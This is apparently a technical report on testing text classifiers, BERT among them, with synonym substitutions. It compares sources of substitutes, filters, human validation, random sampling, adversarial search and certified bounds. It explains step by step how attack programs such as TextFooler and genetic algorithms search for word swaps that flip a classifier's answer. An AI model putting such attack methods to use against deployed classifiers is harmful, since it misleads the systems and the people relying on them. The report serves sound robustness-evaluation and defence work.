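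In the 2016 paper, Li and colleagues did alter the test texts, by replacing random words with a placeholder. When they hid each word with a probability of 0.3, the baseline's accuracy on MR fell from 80.5 to 76.5. At least 4% of the answers must have changed, and as many as 43% could have (the 19.5% that were wrong before plus the 23.5% that were wrong after). Hiding words also isn't a fair basis for an equivalence test, because if the placeholder covers "dull" in "a dull film", even a human reader can't tell what the reviewer thought. The 2016 paper ends with a plan to try more realistic changes to language. Li and colleagues carried out that plan in 2017 with synonym swaps, but applied them to the training texts.

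In one experiment in the 2017 paper, Li and colleagues altered the test input by adding noise to the numbers that represent the words. A change of only 1% brought the network down to the level of random guessing on MR, which they used to argue that such networks are fragile. But they used the correct label to compute noise that would increase the network's error as much as possible, and the shifted numbers generally don't correspond to any word. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real synonyms change the network's answers.

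### The cat sentence

Li and colleagues illustrated their four programs with one sentence, "The cat sat on the mat". With counter-fitted vectors it became "The pet stood onto the mat", and with WordNet it became "The kat sat on the flatness". None of the five replacements is a synonym of the original word as used in the sentence. Manino and colleagues reused the original sentence and the counter-fitted version as their example of a source input and a follow-up input.

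| Original | Replacement | Source | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | pet | Vectors | A broader word, which covers dogs and goldfish too |
| sat | stood | Vectors | A different action |
| on | onto | Vectors | A function word, which the filter should have excluded |
| cat | kat | WordNet | Wrong sense: the leaves of a shrub |
| mat | flatness | WordNet | Wrong sense: a lack of gloss |

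"Pet" is the most defensible of these, since it only loses some detail. "Stood" changes the meaning, because a cat that is standing isn't sitting. Words used in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, and "sat" and "stood" appear in many of the same sentences. Counter-fitting pushes apart the vectors of words listed as opposites, but the list may well not have included this pair.

Replacing "on" with "onto" contradicts the procedure Li and colleagues describe, because "on" is a preposition here and prepositions are not among the four permitted parts of speech. They don't comment on this. "On" can also be an adverb, as in "walk on", so the software that labels parts of speech may have mislabeled it. Even when a test's description includes a filter, the program may not have applied it correctly, and a reader can check this by looking through a sample of the altered texts.

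Both WordNet swaps come from including synonyms for every meaning of a word. Open English WordNet lists "cat" and "kat" together as names for the leaves of *Catha edulis*, which people chew as a stimulant. It also groups "mat" with "flatness", "matt" and "matte" for a surface without highlights or gloss. Both entries are correct, but neither meaning applies to a cat on a floor mat. Most readers would probably take "kat" for a misspelling of "cat", so that swap would work more like a typing error than a synonym.

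For some tasks, the true class survives even these replacements:

| Task | "The pet stood onto the mat" | "The kat sat on the flatness" |
|---|---|---|
| English or another language | Same class | Same class |
| Statement or question | Same class | Same class |
| About animals or not | Same class | Doubtful, if "kat" means the plant |
| Which animal the text is about | No longer clear | Clear only if "kat" is a misspelling |
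| Sitting or standing | Different class | Same class |
| Grammatical or not | Probably different | Probably the same, though it makes little sense |
| Positive or negative opinion | No right class | No right class |

The last row matters most, since three of the four collections in the experiment were about positive and negative opinions. "The cat sat on the mat" expresses no opinion. If a classifier that must choose between "positive" and "negative" puts the original in one class and the altered version in the other, this counts as a violation of the equivalence property. A violation usually shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but that reasoning requires a right answer that both texts share, and here the classifier has no right answer to choose. With a third class for neutral texts, all three versions would belong there, and a changed answer would again show an error.

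The example therefore illustrates the structure of a single-input relation. It also shows, perhaps by accident, that the class for a broad task can stay the same even when the replacements ruin the meaning. It is a bad model for building a substitution set, and it can't serve as evidence against any classifier, since neither Li and colleagues nor Manino and colleagues report a predicted class for any version of the sentence. "The cat sat on the rug" would have been a better follow-up input, because it changes one word and keeps the same class for every task in the table that has a right answer.

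## Choosing the substitute words

"Rug" works as a substitute for "mat" in the cat sentence, and any English speaker could think of it. A test on thousands of texts needs too many substitutes to choose by hand, so testers usually have a program propose candidates and then remove the bad ones. Most candidates are bad, and the usual automatic filters miss many of them.

### Why exact synonyms are rare

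Very few pairs of words are exact synonyms, which can be swapped in any sentence without making a difference. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, developed a computational model of the differences between near-synonyms so that translation and text-generation software could pick the best word for a situation. Near-synonyms can differ in denotation (what a word refers to), attitude (the approval or disapproval a speaker expresses by choosing it) or style (such as its formality and force). For instance, "helper" means nearly the same as "assistant" but is less formal.

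Words can also share a core meaning but differ in what else they imply. In lecture slides, Hirst groups "error", "mistake", "blunder", "slip" and "lapse" in one cluster and lists stupidity and blameworthiness among their differences. Calling a mistake a "blunder" is harsher than calling it a "slip".

Whether a difference between synonyms matters depends on the labels. Sentiment labels depend mostly on attitude, and topic labels mostly on denotation. Toxicity labels, which mark abusive comments, depend on both attitude and style, because a coarse word can turn criticism into abuse.

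| Swap | Main difference | Sentiment | Topic | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company tested a rocket" → "missile" | Denotation | Same | May change from spaceflight to weapons | Same |
| "My uncle is thrifty" → "stingy" | Attitude | Changes | Same | Doubtful |
| "The assistant found my coat" → "helper" | Style (formality) | Same | Same | Same |
| "Your argument is nonsense" → "crap" | Style (coarseness) | Same | Same | May change |

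A dictionary is an especially poor guide to substitutes when testing a toxicity classifier, because a slur and a neutral name can refer to the same group of people.

### WordNet

A program looks a word up in WordNet and takes the other members of its synonym groups as candidates. WordNet lists opposites separately, so they rarely get in. The main problem is that programs often use the groups for every meaning of the word, which is how "flatness" can end up replacing "mat".

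Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often a substitute is a synonym for the wrong meaning of the original word. They examined 4,140 news texts altered by PWWS, an attack program that searches WordNet for word swaps that make a classifier change its answer. Of its 26,600 swaps, 20.2% used a synonym for the right meaning and 75.4% used a synonym for some other meaning. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. An appendix classifies the same swaps slightly differently and gives 16.2% and 73.2%. Both splits are approximate because they used software to identify each word's meaning, and such software makes mistakes.

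In one of these texts, "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Yield" can mean "grant", and a "bailiwick" is a field of study, but the headline doesn't use "grant" or "study" in those senses. The classifier sorted news into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and the substitutions made a headline about research look like one about money.

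A substitute with the right meaning can still make a sentence unnatural. For "I highly recommend it", Chiang and Lee identify "commend" as the only valid WordNet substitute, because "urge" and "advocate" belong to another meaning of "recommend". But few reviewers would write "I highly commend it". WordNet also returns dictionary forms, so a program has to turn "movie" into "movies" when it replaces "films".

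WordNet suits a test that needs a repeatable, documented list of synonyms, provided most of the words to be replaced have one common meaning. If many have several, someone must first choose which meaning applies.

### Counter-fitted vectors

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) introduced counter-fitted vectors, which keep words with opposite meanings apart. To find candidate substitutes for a word, a program takes the *k* words with the nearest vectors. It usually measures nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

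The tester sets *k* and a minimum similarity. TextFooler, another attack program, takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.5. The earlier search by Alzantot and colleagues took 8 neighbours and limited the squared distance between the vectors to 0.5. The two limits look alike but differ a lot. For vectors *u* and *v* of length 1, with angle θ between them:

‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

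A squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75, which is much stricter than TextFooler's cosine threshold of 0.5. Anyone who copies a threshold from a paper should check whether it is a squared distance or a cosine similarity.

Each word has a single vector whatever it means in the sentence, so the neighbours of an ambiguous word come from several meanings. A word's neighbours also include its other forms and related words that are not synonyms. For example, TextFooler replaced "Singapore" with "Malaysia" in one news text. Vectors are a reasonable choice when a test has to cover a large vocabulary and somebody will check the list of substitutes afterwards.

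### Masked language models

A masked language model, such as BERT, is a network trained to fill in hidden words. To replace a word, a program can hide it and take the model's most probable predictions as candidates. The program can also leave the word visible and have the model predict the word in that position, which keeps the predictions closer to the original.

This method uses the sentence to choose candidates, so they tend to fit the grammar, but they may not keep the meaning. In "The film was ___", "great" and "terrible" fit equally well, so the version that hides the original word is a bad choice for testing sentiment classifiers.

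Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news texts and drew 30 candidates for each word from the vectors and from both versions of BERT. The table shows the average number of each type among the 30.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the right meaning | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym for another meaning | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
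| Opposite | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

"Synonym" here means that WordNet lists the word as one. That is stricter than a classifier test requires, and the last row contains some usable words. Chiang and Lee print the full lists for a few words of one headline, "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". These are some of the candidates:

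| Word | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | personal, undercover, soldier | google, ukrainian, baltimore | independent, billionaire, public |
| Team | squad, group, appliance | company, helicopter, fan | crew, group, ballot |
| Sets | establishes, gambling, toys | announced, predicted, 3rd | announces, establishes, draws |

The word vectors give "soldier" for "private" because a private is also a rank in the army. When the word is hidden, BERT gives "helicopter" for "team", presumably because a helicopter could also have a launch date. It does better when the word is visible, but it still gives "public" for "private". "Second Independent Crew Announces Launch Date" would work well for a topic classifier, but a person has to pick "independent", "crew" and "announces" out of ninety words.

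Masked language models are most useful for replacing words whose meaning depends heavily on the sentence, but only if the original word stays in the model's input and a separate step checks that the substitute keeps the meaning.

### Rewriting by a large language model

The tester can give a large language model the sentence, the word to replace and the labels, and ask for substitutes that leave the label unchanged. Because the model uses the whole sentence, it should choose a synonym for the wrong meaning less often than a dictionary lookup does. Its substitutes also usually have the right word endings.

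A language model that rewrites a whole sentence may change more than the chosen word. It may correct the spelling or soften a rude remark, which would spoil a toxicity test. It may also give a different answer the next time. It's safer to ask the model only for a list of single words, save the list, and use an ordinary program to insert them.

The test can also become too easy if the model that proposes the words is the classifier under test, or is closely related to it, because it may favour words that it already treats alike. The programs in the human studies described below didn't use such models, so their figures don't show how good these substitutes are. For now, a large language model seems best suited to drafting a list that a person then checks, especially for slang and ambiguous words.

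### Lists made by hand, and drug names

Someone who knows the subject can also write the synonym list by hand. This is slow and covers few words, but the author can leave out a pair like "inexpensive" and "cheap" for one task and keep it for another. A handmade list makes sense when the texts use specialized vocabulary or when most of the classifier's answers depend on a few words. The author will still miss some words and some sentences where a substitute sounds awkward.

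In medicine, existing references already list many synonyms. A tester can confirm in a drug reference that Zoloft is a brand name of the antidepressant sertraline, instead of relying on a feeling for English. If a classifier sorts patients' messages into refill requests, side effects and appointments, "I've run out of Zoloft" and "I've run out of sertraline" belong in the same class, so the substitute is probably not to blame if the answer changes. The title of a 2024 paper by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues states its main finding: *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*.

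Even these pairs differ in style. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) looks at the mental health treatments that large language models recommend and includes a small exploratory count of brand names. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the brand name, among answers that named the drug in either form.

| Drug | Question from a clinician | From a caregiver | From a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
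| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5 | 29.2 | 35.3 |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4 | 31.1 | 36.7 |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1 | 84.8 | 85.0 |

The models used brand names less with clinicians. If people write in a similar way, a classifier that guesses whether a patient or a clinician wrote a message could reasonably change its answer when the drug name changes. Swapping drug names is therefore unsafe for testing that classifier, although it is safe for testing one that identifies refill requests.

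Replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name can make a sentence meaningless. For example, "I switched from Zoloft to sertraline to save money" becomes "I switched from sertraline to sertraline to save money". The tester can use a reference list to confirm that two names share an active ingredient, but still has to exclude texts that compare the brand with the generic.

### Filtering by part of speech and word sense

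A part-of-speech filter takes little computation and comes first. It rejects, for example, a noun as a substitute for an adjective. TextFooler's filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which can turn "Unions representing workers" into "Syndicates portrayal worker". It's better to require the same part of speech and the same form, so that only a plural noun can replace a plural noun. This excludes some candidates, but a program can recover many of them by adding the right ending.

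A grammar checker is a weak second check on the substitute words. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which the free checker LanguageTool had found no errors, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text.

Software can estimate which WordNet meaning a word has in its sentence, so that the program takes substitutes only from the synonym group for that meaning. Chiang and Lee recommend this as a first improvement. The tester can also restrict the test to words with one common meaning, but this leaves out words like "cheap", which a classifier may well handle badly.

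Many programs rely on a minimum vector similarity instead. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates synonyms for the right meaning from bad candidates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The threshold scored 0.980 against opposites and at least 0.900 against random words. It scored only 0.627 against synonyms for the wrong meaning and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, which means that those forms tend to have higher similarity than the right synonyms.

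A low similarity threshold lets in words with the wrong meaning. Raising it removes many true synonyms and still lets in word forms that don't fit the sentence. For example, a stricter version of TextFooler changed "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed".

### Filtering by language-model score

A language-model score, which Li and colleagues used to choose among candidates, can also serve to reject altered texts. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, describe a tool that grades altered texts and includes a score of this kind. The tool hides each word of the altered text in turn and records the probability that BERT gives to the hidden word. It then combines the lowest probability with the average:

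naturalness = 0.6 × lowest + 0.4 × average

The lowest value gets the larger weight because one absurd word would hardly affect the average for a long review. Huang and colleagues rejected texts that scored below 0.21.

One of their examples shows the limits of this filter. A program changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" by replacing "powerful" with "terrible". The new sentence scored 0.22 and passed because its English is natural, even though it now criticizes the film instead of praising it.

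A higher threshold removes more strange sentences, but it also removes correct but rare substitutes. The test then uses mostly common words, which probably appeared often in the classifier's training data, and may miss faults with rarer ones. A fixed threshold also rejects reviews that were oddly written originally. Comparing the score with the original review's score avoids this last problem.

### Filtering by sentence similarity

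Another filter turns the whole original and altered texts into vectors and requires a minimum cosine similarity between them. But the texts share nearly all their words, so the similarity stays high whatever the new words mean. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text and found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as slowly as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or above, while attack programs often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower.

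The attack program BAE compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original input, so the meaning can drift as it can through a chain of near-synonyms.

The AEON tool reduces the first weakness by also comparing patches, which are short stretches of about five words around each change:

similarity = 0.1 × least similar patch + 0.2 × average patch + 0.7 × whole text

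The sentence with "terrible" scored 0.58, well below the sentiment threshold of 0.87, so the filter rejected it. Huang and colleagues set higher thresholds of 0.90 for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.91 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Whether somebody watched a film at home or at the cinema rarely affects the sentiment of a review, but it can determine whether another statement follows from the review.

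Huang and colleagues tried the filters on real test results. Four methods of altering text, including some that do more than swap synonyms, produced 8,000 test cases for the three tasks. The classifiers appeared to fail on 3,262 of them. The researchers sampled 500 of these and asked three people to label each text. In 44% of the sample, the readers' label differed from the one the test had assumed, so the failure was a false alarm. Among the cases that passed both AEON thresholds, the false-alarm rate was lower, but still 26.2%.

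Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, set their similarity thresholds by asking people. They showed crowdworkers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the answers they chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated altered texts at sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten people rate each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was the same.

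The table compares TextFooler with a version that uses these thresholds and a grammar checker. Raters scored from 1 to 5 whether the swaps preserved the meaning, where 4 is "agree". The success rate is the percentage of texts for which the program found swaps that changed the classifier's answer. The comparison covers the film reviews in IMDB and MR and the business reviews in Yelp.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
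|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| Success rate, strict version | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Success rate, strict but without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 |
| Success rate, strict but without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 |

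The word threshold made the most difference. Removing the grammar checker barely changed the success rate.

Many of the original successes probably came from bad substitutes, but the experiment can't show that most did, because the strict thresholds also remove good substitutes. Not every surviving swap is a synonym, even with an average rating above 4. For example, one strict success came from replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

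Strict thresholds make the test smaller. From the same 9,595 training sentences, the original program produced 7,382 altered texts that changed the classifier's answer, and the strict one produced 825. Strict thresholds suit a tester who can't inspect many failures by hand. Looser ones cover more vocabulary, but the tester has to discard more bad pairs afterwards.

### Checking substitutes with human readers

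People make the final check on the substitutes, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so they asked raters whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Even so, on average only about five of the ten raters chose the same point on the scale.

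Someone testing a classifier can ask readers the simpler question of which class the text belongs to. Huang and colleagues asked their readers for these labels and report substantial agreement among them. The question also fits the test, which requires that a swap leave the text's class unchanged.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) studied this question with 378 adults in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They ran nine attack programs on sentiment classifiers and kept only texts of 50 words or fewer. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, and never saw both versions of the same text in this part of the study. The table shows how often participants correctly labelled texts altered by seven of the programs.

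| Program | Source of substitutes | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked model, word visible | 55.4 |
| CLARE | Masked model, word hidden | 55.4 |
| PSO | HowNet, a database of word meanings | 63.5 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked model, word hidden | 71.1 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9 |
| Unaltered texts | None | 88.8 |

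The two vector-based programs, IGA and Kuleshov, reached 87.5% and 86.8%, which did not differ significantly from the results for unaltered texts. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so readers had little idea of the original opinion after BAE and CLARE had altered the texts.

That is compatible with Chiang and Lee's finding of hardly any true synonyms among the vector candidates, because a complaint can remain a complaint even when a word is replaced by a poor synonym. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was only 2.47 out of 4. The programs also differ in their filters. TextFooler checks part of speech and two kinds of similarity, while PWWS has no filter for meaning or grammar. The table therefore compares complete programs, and WordNet with a good filter might do much better than 74.8%.

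Across all nine programs, participants chose the correct label for 71.9% of the altered texts and disagreed with it on about 28%. They also disagreed with the correct label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the swaps account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

The rate is probably lower for randomly chosen synonyms, because the study included only altered texts that had changed a classifier's answer. A swap that reverses the meaning is more likely to do that than one that preserves it. The same selection affects the figures from Huang and colleagues and from Morris and colleagues.

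Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words replaced and the share of correct labels, although texts with more replacements were less clear and looked more suspicious. The lack of correlation only weakly supports replacing many words at once, because an attack program normally stops when the classifier's answer changes. The texts with only one or two swaps may therefore be those in which a single swap was drastic.

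A tester can run the same kind of check on a small scale by mixing altered and unaltered texts and giving them to readers who don't know which is which. The unaltered texts are necessary because readers disagree about some reviews even when no words have been replaced. If readers label 89 of 100 unaltered texts correctly and 87 of 100 altered ones, the substitutes probably do little harm overall. If they label only 70 of the altered texts correctly, the tester should search the list for the words that caused the difference.

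## Choosing how many variants to try: sampling, search or proof

Even a short text with a few substitutes per word can have millions of variants. If a text has *n* replaceable words with *m* substitutes each, there are *m* + 1 options per word, counting the word itself, and (*m* + 1)ⁿ versions of the text, including the original. Ten words with four substitutes each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, versions.

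If some words have more substitutes than others, the tester calculates the number of versions by multiplying together the number of options for each word. Jia and colleagues give a median of 10³¹ versions for a film review in IMDB. At a million versions per second, a classifier would need more than 10¹⁷ years to classify them all.

A limit on the number of replacements helps a lot. To change exactly *k* words, the tester picks *k* of the *n* positions and one of the *m* substitutes for each, which gives C(*n*, *k*) × *m*ᵏ variants, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the positions. For the text with 10 replaceable words:

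| Most words replaced | Number of variants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 760 |
| 3 | 8,440 |
| 4 | 62,200 |
| 10 | 9,765,624 |

### What "the relation holds" can mean

Manino and colleagues write the follow-up input as *T*(*x*), as if each text had only one. With millions of variants, a tester who reports that the relation holds for a text could mean any of these:

- A randomly chosen variant kept the predicted class.
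- A program searched for a variant that changes the class and didn't find one.
- No permitted variant changes the class.

Sampling, search and proof can lead to different conclusions about the same text. If 100 of the 9,765,624 variants change the class, a random variant will almost certainly keep the original class, but a good search may well find one of the 100. Even if the search finds none of them, the claim that every variant keeps the class is false.

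Random sampling estimates average-case robustness, which is the share of variants for which the classifier keeps its original answer. Worst-case robustness requires the classifier to keep that answer for every variant. A search can disprove worst-case robustness by finding one variant that changes the answer, but only a proof can establish it.

### Drawing variants at random

Let *q* be the share of a text's variants that change the predicted class. The chance that *r* independent random draws include at least one such variant is 1 − (1 − *q*)ʳ.

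| Share that change the class | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The tester therefore learns little about rare failures from ten passes. After 300 passes in a row, the tester can be fairly confident that *q* is below 1%, because if *q* were 1% or more, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. To learn about the classifier as a whole rather than its behavior on one text, it's usually better to spread the draws over many texts.

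The value of *q* depends on how the program draws variants. If it picks at random, with equal chances, from all 9,765,625 versions of the example text, it changes eight of the 10 words on average, because each word has a one in five chance of staying. Only 40 of those versions change a single word. Even with a limit of two replacements, 720 of the 760 variants change two words. A tester who mainly cares about single swaps should fix the number of replacements before drawing the positions and the substitutes.

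*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* estimates the share of passing variants for each text and gives a formula for the number of draws. For the estimate to lie within ε of the true share with probability above 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

*N* > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

variants. With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005 this comes to about 4,793, and the experiments used 5,000 per text. An estimate of 100% then still allows for a true share of 97.5%, so even 5,000 passes are no proof. The experiments checked each answer against a human label, but the formula works just as well for the equivalence property.

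### Searching for a variant that fails

A search uses the classifier's scores to decide which variant to try next. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. For "A dull film with a fine cast", the word-counting classifier from the beginning of this report gives "positive" a score of 0.57. Deleting "fine" lowers that to 0.33, "film" to 0.40 and "cast" to 0.55, while deleting "dull" raises it to 0.86.

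The program then goes down the ranking and, for each word, tries every substitute that passes its filters. If any substitutes change the class, it picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves to the next word. Suppose replacing "fine" with "good" gives a score of 0.62 and replacing it with "nice" gives 0.55. The program keeps "nice", moves to "film" and tries "movie", which lowers the score to 0.35 and changes the class to "negative".

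The first swap wasn't necessary, since the "movie" swap alone lowers the score to 0.38. Putting the original words back one at a time after a successful search shows which swaps are needed to cause the failure.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm that kept a population of 60 altered texts. Texts with higher scores for the wrong class were more likely to become parents. The program built a new text by choosing each word at random from one of two parents, then swapped one more word. This is slower than a word-by-word search but can find combinations that such a search misses. The genetic algorithm changed a small neural network's answer on 97% of 1,000 film reviews, compared with 52% for a simpler search that made the same kind of swap without a population.

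Jin and colleagues' test of TextFooler on BERT, one of the best text classifiers available in 2019, became a standard reference. BERT correctly classified 90.9% of 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB test reviews, but only 13.6% after TextFooler altered them. TextFooler replaced 6.1% of the words on average and ran the classifier about 1,134 times per review.

Papers calculate the search's success rate in different ways. The search cut BERT's accuracy by 77.3 points from 90.9%, so it succeeded on 85% of the reviews that BERT had got right. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all the test texts instead, which would give 77% here. Neither figure is a violation rate, which would also count class changes on reviews that the classifier got wrong from the start.

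If a search finds no variant that changes the classifier's answer, that is weak evidence that none exists. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* tested three search methods on BERT with 1,000 IMDB reviews, giving each method the same substitutes, at most five per word. TextFooler's method changed BERT's answer on 71.4% of the reviews, a method based on particle swarms on 87.1% and the paper's own method on 89.9%. So for at least 185 reviews, TextFooler's method missed a combination of permitted substitutes that would have changed the answer.

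The gap can be larger when the programs also differ in which swaps they permit. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), the program A2T succeeded on 25.4% of the texts that a BERT classifier had got right, while TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% with the same classifier and data. Saying that a classifier "resisted attack" means little without naming the program and its settings.

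The methods have changed less than the classifiers. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still tests with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, all from the same period, partly because the common toolkit TextAttack has little support for newer programs. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) again uses a genetic algorithm. The percentages above come from small networks and BERT, so they are not a reliable guide to current large language models. The search may also need to change, because TextFooler and the genetic algorithm both use the classifier's scores to tell whether a swap has brought it closer to changing its answer. Some language models return only the name of a class, without these scores.

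### How one classifier can pass and fail

BERT did badly under search but well under random sampling. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports both results for IMDB reviews with up to a quarter of the words replaced. The best search found a variant that BERT misclassified for 89.9% of the reviews, changing about 4.5 words on average. But for 90.66% of the reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of the random variants correctly.

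Both can be true because most reviews have some variants that fail, but few of each review's variants do. The paper concludes that such classifiers are usually robust when nobody is trying to fool them. That seems broadly right for BERT, but the argument depends on writers being equally likely to choose any of the synonyms. Real writers choose "movie" far more often than "talkie", so a failure on "movie" does more harm than its share of the variants suggests. Drawing substitutes in proportion to how often people use them would give a more realistic estimate.

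### Why a search favours bad substitutes

Substitutes that change a sentence's meaning are the most likely to change the classifier's answer, and a search tends to pick them because it chooses the substitute that moves the score most at each word. For example, if the options for "inexpensive" are "affordable", "low-priced" and "cheap", a search on a classifier that handles the sentence well will probably pick "cheap", which can imply poor quality. As the classifier improves, bad substitutes account for a larger share of the failures that a search finds.

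A few bad entries in a synonym list can affect a search more than a random sample. Suppose 5% of the swaps on the list are bad, meaning that they change the text's true class. A single swap chosen at random then has a 5% chance of being bad. A text with 10 replaceable words and four substitutes for each has 40 possible swaps. If the bad swaps are spread independently, the chance that at least one of the 40 is bad is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The search tries many of the 40 and keeps those with the strongest effect on the classifier's output.

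Still, many search results are real faults. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, the network classified a review as negative with 78% confidence. The program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the network switched to "positive", although the review still read as negative. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Even so, a synonym list that is good enough for random sampling may need another round of checking before it is used in a search.

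### Trying every variant

The simplest proof is to run the classifier on every permitted variant. If they all get the same class as the original, the relation holds for that text. This works for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text, without retraining it or knowing how it works. With at most two replacements, the example text needs only 760 runs.

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* did this for BERT on 200 test texts per collection. The table shows the percentage of texts for which every variant passed. The last column gives the average time for an IMDB review that passed.

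| Most words replaced | Sentences from film reviews (MR) | Full reviews (IMDB) | Time per IMDB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 60.0 | 74.1 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 4 | 32.5 | not reported | not reported |

A single swap could change the answer for one in five short sentences. Answers changed less often for full reviews, probably because they contain more evidence for the right class. Each additional replacement multiplies the number of variants, so even with faster hardware, a test that allows 20 replacements in a long review needs another kind of proof.

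### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues adapted to word swaps, covers all combinations at once by computing a range that must contain the classifier's score for every variant. For example, a tiny linear classifier might represent each word by two numbers, *A* and *B*, and label a text "positive" if the total of *A* over its words minus the total of *B* is above zero. The text is "A fine film", in which "a" adds zero to both totals, "fine" can be replaced by "good", and "film" can be replaced by "movie".

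| Word | *A* | *B* | *A* − *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

1. For each position, take the lowest and highest value of each number. "Fine" and "good" give 0.8 to 0.9 for *A* and 0.3 to 0.5 for *B*. "Film" and "movie" give 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.3.
2. Add the ranges. The total of *A* lies between 1.0 and 1.3, and the total of *B* between 0.4 and 0.8.
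3. Combine the ends that make the score as low as possible. *A* counts in favour of "positive" and *B* against it, so the lowest possible score is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Since 0.2 is above zero, all four versions are classified as positive, and the tester didn't have to run any of them. The same three steps work for a review with 10³¹ versions.

The bound of 0.2 is conservative, because the lowest score any version gets is 0.5, for "good film" or "good movie". The calculation gives 0.2 because it pairs the low *A* of "fine" with the high *B* of "good", a combination no actual word has.

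If "picture" is added as a third option for "film", with *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.6, the highest total of *B* rises to 1.1 and the lower bound falls to 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1. The method can then no longer certify the text, although all six versions still score at least 0.3. Failure to certify a text therefore does not show that a synonym swap changes the classifier's answer.

A neural network repeats such calculations in many layers, and the slack tends to grow as the method carries the ranges from each layer to the next. To limit this growth, Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep the ranges narrow as well as to give right answers. The table shows the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The true percentage of reviews that the network classifies correctly in every version lies between the values in its two columns.

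| Training | Correct after a genetic search (%) | Certified correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With randomly altered copies of the training texts | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

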